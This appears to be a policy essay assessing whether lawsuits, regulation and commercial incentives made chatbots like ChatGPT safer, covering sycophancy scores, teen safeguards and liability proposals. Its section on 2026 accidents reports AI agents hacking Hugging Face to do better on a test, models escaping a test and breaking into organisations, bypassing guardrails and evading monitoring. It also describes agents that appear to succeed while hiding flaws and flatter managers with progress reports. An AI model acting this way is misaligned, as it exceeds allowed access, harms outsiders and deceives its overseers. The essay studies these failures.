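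| Event | Months after GPT-4o's release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the flattering update | 11 |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o as the default model | 15 |
| Adam Raine's parents sue | 15 |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 21 |
| A judge groups the Raines' case with 11 others | 21 |
| No verdict yet (December 2026) | 31 |

The Raines sued 19 days after OpenAI stopped using GPT-4o as the default. The first social media verdict came 50 months after the first major suit. If the Raines' case takes as long, the jury will decide in October 2029, almost four years after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

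OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025, about one every two months. At that pace, it would release three or four models in the seven months Garcia waited for a ruling, and 25 in the 50 months before a verdict. The features at issue in the Meta cases change more slowly. Facebook had had autoplay and infinite scroll for more than a decade when the juries ruled, so the verdicts came very late but still applied to features people used every day.

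A late verdict can still deter a company, because OpenAI would owe damages for what GPT-4o did whether or not it still offered the model. Delay makes the threat smaller, but not negligible. At an interest rate of 10%, the cost today of paying $10 million in 50 months is:

$10 million ÷ 1.1^(50/12) = $6.7 million

The company therefore has about two-thirds of the incentive that an immediate payment would give it. A start-up that may not exist in four years has much less incentive.

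A slow court can't protect the people who are using the model now. A ruling about one model's replies may also have little bearing on its successors, because OpenAI can argue that it has since fixed the fault. Requirements that apply to a company's whole service last longer. New York's rule on detecting suicidal users, for example, covers any companion chatbot that meets its definition, including models released after the law took effect.

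## Whether chatbots became measurably safer

ChatGPT reinforces delusions much less than it did in early 2025, and independent tests support OpenAI's claims about this. The evidence on suicidal users is more mixed, and the protections for teenagers often fail. Hardly anyone has retested the small companion apps.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI made six main safety changes to ChatGPT in about a year.

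| Date | Change | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reminders to take a break | Newspapers reported on delusional users |
| September 2025 | Parental controls | The Raines sued; the FTC opened its inquiry |
| October 2025 | Update to GPT-5 for users in distress | A Senate committee heard from bereaved parents |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | California's companion chatbot law took effect |
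| May 2026 | Safety summaries | Families sued over the Tumbler Ridge shooting |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sued; a judge ordered Meta to protect teenagers |

The timing is only weak evidence that pressure worked, because hardly a month passed in this period without a new suit, law or hearing, so almost any change would have followed one. OpenAI also started some changes before the events that seem to explain them. When parental controls went live, three months before California's law took effect, the company already described them as a step towards age prediction, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*. GPT-5, which was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, came out 19 days before the Raines sued.

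The break reminders are better evidence that pressure mattered, because the idea had stalled inside OpenAI for months.

Other companies acted too. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Meta said it would train them to avoid romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial. Anthropic described its safeguards for suicidal users in December 2025, the same month that 42 attorneys general demanded protection against "delusional outputs". Replika added age checks after Italy blocked it in 2023.

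Google opened Gemini to children under 13 in 2025, through accounts that their parents manage. This added controls but also widened access. JCOTS lists a news report from March 2026 about a lawsuit that blames Gemini for a man's suicide.

### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations based on real use and reports the share of replies that don't break its rules. The scores below come from the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety document OpenAI released with a new model.

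| Test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion, psychosis or mania | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |

The October update greatly improved the first score. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model with different weaknesses would have scored higher on those cases even if it were no safer overall.

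The scores also vary between documents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 16 days earlier, compares the same August and October versions and reports that the update cut failures on suicidal intent from 12.6% to 6.7%. The later document shows no difference, so a change of a few points is weak evidence that a model's safety changed.

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had made warmer after customers complained, did slightly worse than the October version on delusions and emotional reliance. The difference could be noise, but early measurements on real users also suggested worse performance on emotional reliance. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in those measurements. It released the model and said it would investigate.

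Clinicians' ratings showed less improvement than automated grading. On OpenAI's automated test of mental health conversations, the October update to GPT-5 cut failures by 89% compared with the August version. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found only 39% fewer undesirable replies. The gap is surprising because GPT-4o should have been easier to beat. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had reported that GPT-5 was already more than 25% better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. But the two sets of conversations differed, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that failures in real conversations fell by 65%.

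Later models did not improve steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests with simulated users who react to each reply, which is closer to a real conversation. On self-harm, GPT-5.1 scored 84.5%, GPT-5.2 92.0% and GPT-5.3 91.1%. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 had got worse on self-harm, but saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in that later model's self-harm or mental health scores.

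A score of 91.1% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts single replies. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 20 replies would be:

1 − 0.911²⁰ = 84%

Failures in real use probably cluster in a few conversations, and OpenAI makes these tests deliberately hard, so the failure rate for ordinary users is far lower than in the tests. But one bad reply may be enough to hurt someone, and a per-reply score doesn't show how the risk builds up over a long conversation.

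OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did much better than its predecessors in conversations where signs of suicidal or violent intent emerge only gradually.

### Testing ChatGPT the way people use it

Most outside researchers test a model through its API, the connection software developers use, because this is easy to automate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) also tested the ChatGPT website. Another AI model played a user who believed in a conspiracy, showed signs of mania or had a pseudoscientific theory. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies. The study included 14 conversations of 20 turns with each version.

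On the website, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion or raising the emotional stakes was about three times as common with GPT-4o as with GPT-5. But GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply, and more often than it disagreed.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, which is safer for someone whose delusion is growing.

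A researcher who tested only through the API would have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website and suggested outside help about 40 times less often, while GPT-5 looked somewhat safer through the API than on the website.

An API test of GPT-5 in mid-August 2025 found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, helpful behaviour was far more common than harmful. They warn that test results can go out of date within weeks. The change also probably supports OpenAI's account, because the company updated the model on 3 October.

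These conversations were few and short, and none used ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. The simulated users also had no life outside the conversation. One kept typing to GPT-5 while saying that it was in an ambulance and then that it had reached the hospital, and GPT-5 responded positively.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the chat logs of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. A second model then checked the reply for harmful behaviour, and its judgements matched those of human graders about 78% of the time.

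| Share of replies that showed the behaviour | Original chatbot | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a personal bond and similar | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Help with self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The original replies are a poor baseline because the researchers picked these conversations for the chatbot's bad behaviour. Comparing the two replayed models is fairer, and GPT-5.4 did much better than the other model on all four measures. It also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots.

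Some of this progress only reversed an earlier decline. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, produced delusional content in 32.3% of replies and was about as sycophantic as GPT-5.4. OpenAI took almost two years to bring sycophancy back to its level before GPT-4o.

Other companies' models show less consistent progress. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of replies, more than a smaller model from the same series. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to have a bond with the user, or made a similar claim, about twice as often as the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5. A 2026 version of xAI's Grok produced delusional content in 70% of replies and helped with self-harm or violence in 11.6%, almost as often as the original chatbots.

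Moore and colleagues advise against ranking the companies, since their models came out at different times. Still, OpenAI has faced most of the lawsuits, and its models clearly improved. This fits the idea that lawsuits mainly change the company that gets sued, though OpenAI also had the worst scandal to recover from.

### Why long conversations remain a problem

People in serious trouble often talk to a chatbot for hours. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the start of a conversation, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

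Moore and colleagues used a different test from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI checks whether a reply breaks its rules, while Moore and colleagues check whether the reply actively discourages the user. A sympathetic reply that says nothing against suicide could pass OpenAI's test and fail theirs, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

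OpenAI's later results also suggest that its 95% figure was too optimistic. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score already above 95% can't rise by half, so OpenAI must have found harder cases on which its models did much worse. It didn't publish the starting scores, so the improvement could have been from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

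Replaying old conversations may make new models look less safe than they are. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs from people with delusions and found that chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages. A statistical model in which the chatbot and the user influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. If that is right, a safer chatbot might have calmed the user early on and kept the conversation from reaching the point where researchers tested it.

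The replays may also make new models look better than they are, because they leave out the memory and hidden instructions that real products use. A proper test would assign users different versions and follow them for months, but researchers could hardly give a deliberately worse version to people at risk of psychosis.

### Whether the protections for teenagers work

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised that the new version would alert parents to some serious dangers and would not "encourage emotional dependence". The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, had just tested ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. It repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total.

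Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, found that when clinicians thought a prompt called for crisis help, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before teen mode launched and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a doctor or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused sexual role-play.

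The Institute also found no improvement in conversations about friendship. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

By contrast, OpenAI's tests for users under 18 showed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, beat the previous model in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance. But the company scores replies against its own standards for teenagers, which a reply might meet without naming a hotline. OpenAI may also have replaced the underlying model with GPT-6 Astra between the Institute's two rounds of testing, so the Institute can't be sure what caused the changes it found.

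ChatGPT's parental alerts performed badly in testing. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in one part of the test, and Fowler counts four in all. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that all the alerts came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced none, even when the tester spoke openly of suicide. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT for the first time may therefore not trigger an alert.

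OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The controls can take several hours to activate. This delay could explain some of the missed alerts, but Fowler says alerts also failed well after that. Parents would probably expect the controls to work immediately, and OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which if anything gives it a reason to be lenient, though it also campaigns for stricter protection of children.

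Age prediction matters even more, because a teenager ChatGPT mistakes for an adult gets none of these protections. The system uses clues such as the account's age and the times of day it is used, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction system for ChatGPT to enhance teen safety*. The Institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

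A week may be too short for a system that relies on long-term habits. OpenAI also has a reason to be cautious, because misjudging even 1% of adults would wrongly restrict millions of them. But this doesn't explain why the system ignores a user who states her age. Even Replika's age check, which the Garante found inadequate, reacted when users said they were under 18.

### Small companion apps

The large assistants have at least been tested repeatedly. Companion apps did far worse than general assistants in the study of adolescent emergencies, and most of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye. But nobody appears to have repeated either test on newer versions, so it is impossible to say whether these apps have improved.

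Apps that let users write their own characters are also harder to test, because an app may offer thousands of them and a result for one is weak evidence of how another will behave. OpenAI publishes its own scores, but small companies rarely do. JCOTS notes that commercial chatbots in general lack independent safety testing and incident reporting.

Improvements at the large companies may not reach these apps, because some small developers adapt freely available models. Moore and colleagues tested one such model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. It produced delusional content in about 13% of replies, slightly less than GPT-5.4, but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies. Unless the developer added safeguards, a companion app built on it might avoid feeding a user's delusions but still fail to discourage suicide. The larger Qwen model was more sycophantic and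 more prone to delusional content, so a bigger model wouldn't necessarily be safer.

### Whether fewer people come to harm

Better replies should reduce harm, but no published figures show that they have. OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated its October 2025 estimate of how many users are unusually attached to ChatGPT, so there is no trend to measure. A second estimate would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI expects its detection methods to change. A fall could also just mean that attached users had left for a companion app.

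User growth offsets part of any improvement. If bad replies became 65% rarer while ChatGPT grew from 800 million to a billion weekly users, the total number of bad replies would fall by 56%, assuming people used it the same way.

Reports from clinicians have the opposite weakness to company data: they come from people with real problems but don't show how common those problems are. In a survey that JCOTS cites, 35% of psychologists said patients had used chatbots as an additional mental health professional, but the chatbots may have helped some of those patients. Reports of chatbot-related psychosis could also rise simply because more doctors now ask about chatbots. Lawsuits lag even further behind, and many of those filed in 2026 concern conversations with GPT-4o.

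National suicide statistics are too crude to show whether chatbots became safer. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If chatbots caused 100 of those deaths and better safeguards prevented half of them, the total would fall by 0.1%, far less than it normally varies from one year to the next.

Asking a random sample of users the same questions about dependence every year would be more informative, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of safer models from changes in who uses chatbots and why. OpenAI could measure the effect of a new safeguard by introducing it for a random half of its users first and comparing how the two groups fared over the following months. It already runs such comparisons to see whether people like a new model.

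## Whether commercial incentives tie AI capability to safety

Some people expect the market to keep AI safe even when it becomes much more capable than today's chatbots. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Customers want AI that does what they intend.
2. A company whose AI is unreliable or harmful loses sales and gets sued.
3. So companies must solve safety in order to sell capability.

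The argument is most convincing for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. If an agent deletes a customer's files while tidying them, it has failed at the job the customer bought it for. Customers will give important work only to agents they trust, so a company can earn more from a capable agent by also making it trustworthy.

In a WIRED interview summarised by Briefly, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argues that the market is partly self-regulating because safety can help sell a product. She compares the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. A video of a dummy flying through a car window looks shocking, but it can help sell the car if the maker then adds a better safety feature.

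Her brother Dario, the chief executive, sounds less comfortable. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast that Anthropic is "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder. Safety work may still help the company commercially in the long run, but he evidently regards it as a commercial disadvantage now.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people adopt new technology much more slowly than researchers invent it. They also expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises the historical pattern behind this view as a period of "safety chaos" before regulation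 catches up with a new technology. Because this argument relies on regulation as well as the market, it holds only if AI spreads slowly enough for regulators to keep up.

*AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that market forces and regulation will influence AI's values more than its developers' personal morals will. That may be true, but it is reassuring only if the market rewards good values, because a market that rewards flattery will produce flattering AI.

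### What customers want

The chatbot record casts doubt on the first premise, because "what customers want" can mean what they choose now, what they would choose if they were well informed, or what is good for them. A man who has quarrelled with his wife may choose the chatbot that takes his side. If he knew how it affected his judgement, he might choose a franker one. Closing the app and talking to her may do him the most good. A company can therefore give him what he chooses without giving him what he would choose if he were well informed or what is good for him.

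For a business buying a coding agent, these three meanings are much closer together, because it can check whether the code works and what it cost. But its interests can still conflict with the seller's, because AI companies charge businesses by the *token*, a small piece of text, and earn more when customers use more tokens or more expensive models. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* points out that this gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to steer customers towards costly models even when cheaper ones would do. Uber had already used up its AI budget for 2026.

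Businesses have noticed overuse of coding agents because it shows up on an invoice that someone in the finance department has to read. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some now make a cheaper model the default for all their staff. Nobody monitors use in this way for a lonely person who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a night.

Some customers also want fewer safeguards, since a safeguard that protects other people may be only an obstacle to the buyer. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a comment praising Anthropic for refusing the US Secretary of War's demand to remove safeguards, although a $200 million contract was at stake. The commenter takes the refusal as evidence that a company can make trustworthiness part of its commercial strategy. The demand is a counterexample to Daniela Amodei's claim that no one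 asks for a less safe product.

### Failures that buyers notice, like or miss

How well each corrective force works depends on how the buyer experiences the failure.

| Failure | Customers | Lawsuits | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers notice it and dislike it, such as broken code or deleted files | Work well | Help when losses are large | Needed mainly when outsiders are harmed |
| Buyers like it, such as flattery | Work badly, and may reward it | Work only when severe harm follows and someone can prove the cause | Can limit specific designs, but struggles to define the fault |
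| Nobody notices until the damage is done, such as a hidden security flaw | Can't react in time | Come too late for the first victims | Can require testing before release |

Hidden failures are the most worrying for more capable AI. Suppose an agent writes software that passes all of a bank's tests but contains a flaw that criminals use to break in a year later. Until then, the bank is a satisfied customer. Commercial pressure gives the developer a strong reason to make the agent appear to do what the bank wants, and a weaker reason to make sure it does. An agent can appear to succeed without succeeding when the bank can't check its work, which is likely to happen more often as agents take on harder tasks.

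Better inspection can help buyers notice hidden failures. One advantage of selling to businesses is that they can afford such inspection, although even they may not be able to examine how a model works inside.

### Reactions to the accidents of 2026

No customer wanted the accidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to do better on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026).

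Axios reported that by late September, the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included bypassing guardrails, hijacking websites and trying to evade monitoring. Most had caused no known real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. But OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

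Business customers did not leave in large numbers after the disclosures. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, tracks what share of its American customers pay each AI developer. In August, just after the first disclosures, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI, both slightly more than in July. In October, after many more disclosures, the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Spending on tokens also rose that month, by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. Without the accidents, these businesses might have spent more or given agents access to more sensitive systems.

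Customers had understandable reasons to stay. The best-known attacks hurt outsiders, and a business that left OpenAI for Anthropic would have moved to another company with similar accidents. Customers also learned about some incidents late. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

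Businesses do react when an agent embarrasses them in front of their own customers. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, in which 74% of firms had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launching it. The most common trigger was exposure of customers' data. The rate was 81% among firms with the most mature oversight, perhaps because they were better at spotting faults. Sinch, which ran the survey, sells communications technology to businesses, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, the contrast with Ramp's data makes sense, because a firm will withdraw an agent that leaks its customers' data but won't cancel a contract because the developer's agents attacked someone else.

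Regulators reacted within about three months, much faster than they did to either social media or chatbots. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, though a subpoena only demands information. The eight states that sued OpenAI that month complained about "cyberhacking agents" as well as harm to teenagers.

OpenAI also paused some development for two weeks in August, its first such pause over safety. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). In September it again paused training of its most capable models. Few customers had left, so something other than lost sales probably prompted these pauses, such as publicity, fear of regulation or the company's own view of the danger. Axios reported that leading AI executives called for slower development and stronger regulation. They would have less reason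 to ask for this if the market already rewarded more careful companies.

### Whether chatbots were an easy test

Pessimists can argue that chatbots were an easy test of commercial incentives, and that the incentives failed it. The victims were identifiable, chat logs recorded what the product had done, and the company could change the model for everyone within days. Yet some of the safeguards appeared only after children had died and their families had sued. Companies will presumably do worse when the victims are harder to identify and the fault is harder to fix.

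Chatbots were a hard test of commercial incentives in one respect, because users liked the behaviour that harmed them. Their record is therefore weak evidence about faults that annoy the buyer, such as an agent deleting files, and much better evidence about flattery in new settings. For example, a manager may prefer an agent that reports good progress on a project to one that keeps raising problems. The company will at least find out about those problems when the project fails.

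OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and about two years later its newer models reinforced delusions much less. Optimists can fairly say that the system worked, if slowly. But it took journalists, lawsuits and legislators as well as customers, so this success doesn't support the claim that a company must solve safety just to make sales.

Optimists can also point out that OpenAI now depends less on lonely users for its income. At the start of 2026, consumers provided 60% of its revenue and businesses 40%. Huxiu's *OpenAI IPO前夕* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's planned stock market listing, reports that the finance chief told investors businesses had overtaken consumers by August. Business buyers' demand for correct answers may therefore shape ChatGPT more than it used to.

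Still, consumers remain too valuable for OpenAI to ignore. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, with just over half from businesses and nearly $5 billion from consumers. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI wanted its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users. This might reduce the pressure to make ChatGPT more habit-forming, or it might lead OpenAI to show more ads to people who already use it habitually. Companies that sell only companion apps have no banks among their customers to demand better products.

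### When it is too late to learn

A two-year delay in fixing a product is tolerable only if the harm in the meantime is limited. Correcting a product after it has caused harm requires people to survive who can complain, sue and redesign it. The harm has to occur repeatedly, so that people can see a pattern. It also has to be reversible, or at least stop when the company acts, and the company has to be able to pay for it.

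For society as a whole, chatbots meet these conditions fairly well. Nothing can reverse a suicide, but OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o and stop it from harming anyone else. An AI that helped someone release a deadly virus might meet none of these conditions, because the virus could keep spreading after the model was withdrawn.

OpenAI also couldn't pay for a disaster that killed a million people. If each death were valued at $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion. Blake reports that the company was approaching a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November 2026, so even if its owners lost everything, they would bear only about 14% of the cost. Character.AI posed the same judgment-proof problem, but OpenAI is one of the most valuable companies in the world.

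Optimists can answer that small accidents usually come before large ones and teach companies how to prevent them. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, led to new safeguards and calls for regulation without killing anyone. But this outcome depended partly on luck. Fortune (2026) reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents ceased to exist. The investigators couldn't establish why, but they thought OpenAI had probably shut down the test without realising what the agents were doing.

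Axios reported that some at OpenAI regard the attack as a one-off because it involved an unreleased model and unusual testing. Researchers say that simple fixes would prevent parts of it. Other executives and researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour, since a resourceful agent may find a route that no human thought to block.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to use small accidents to make companies pay for the risk of large ones. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he proposes letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. The company would pay for the actual damage, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe its conduct might have caused.

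Suppose that releasing a certain model has a probability *p* of causing an accident small enough for the company to pay for, and a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe with harm *H*. If victims of the small accident always sue and win, the punitive damages, *D*, that make the company take full account of the catastrophe are, in simplified form:

*D* = *qH*/*p*

Let the chance of the small accident be 1%, the chance of the catastrophe one in a million and its harm $10 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million, so the punitive damages should be:

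$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

The company then has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, which costs it $10 million on average. That gives it the right incentive to prevent a catastrophe, even though it could never pay for one.

Nobody knows *q*. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the damages should be $10 billion rather than $1 billion, and a jury has no good way of choosing between these figures. Constitutional limits are another obstacle. If the small accident did $50 million of damage, $1 billion would be 20 times as much, well above the ratio beyond which the US Supreme Court has said awards will rarely be acceptable.

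A company could also prevent the small accidents that get it sued without reducing the larger danger. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would therefore base punitive damages largely on how closely the small and large risks are linked. For example, stopping agents from breaking out of tests would reduce both risks, whereas blocking the one website they attacked would do little about the larger one. A court would have to understand the technology well to tell these two fixes apart.

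Ordinary commercial incentives create a similar problem even without punitive damages. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that these incentives are closely related to avoiding warning signs from a company's own models. Companies are therefore likely to pay for research that prevents embarrassing failures. They have less reason to fund work that wouldn't affect visible failures, such as methods for checking that countries comply with an AI treaty.

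Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that his plan has little effect on dangers that give no warning. He also accepts that liability can't deal with every effect of competition. If one company's progress pushes its rivals to move faster and take less care, a court can't reasonably hold the first company responsible for what the others do.

For reasons like these, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. Liability also has a practical advantage over detailed rules because the developer, who usually knows the model best, decides which precautions are worth taking, although that knowledge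 helps only if the developer expects to pay for the harm.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil would also hold developers strictly liable, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* separates changes like this from those that would need legislation, such as compulsory insurance and paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. In his Berkman Klein Center talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he proposed that the insurance required of a developer rise with its models' dangerous capabilities.

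*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing insurance policies to cover most of the AI-related losses seen so far, although insurers can now add clauses that exclude generative AI. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that caused trillions of dollars in losses.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests several ways to raise more money to pay for disasters. The leading AI companies could insure one another through a non-profit insurer they jointly own. They could also sell *catastrophe bonds*, which pay investors interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If a disaster bankrupted the company responsible, the rest of the industry could be required to pay whatever that company still owed.

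These arrangements would give each company a financial reason to care how safe its rivals are, which competition alone does not. But the sums may be too small. If five companies each put $20 billion into a shared insurer, it would hold $100 billion, or 1% of the $10 trillion in the example. Bonds could add more, but investors would struggle to price them because the companies know far more about the risk than anyone else. Insurers and investors could still require inspections before providing cover, and these can prevent accidents too large for any policy to cover.

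Precautions against a disaster that gives no warning would still be needed before a model is in use. OpenAI's August pause was partly such a precaution. Its internal policy had committed it to stop development when a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and it judged that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached that level. But a company can change its own policy or the people who apply it. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that OpenAI dissolved its team for monitoring catastrophic risks that same month and gave the team's duties to other groups. A law could require every developer to pause at the same level of risk, so that none would fall behind a rival by stopping.
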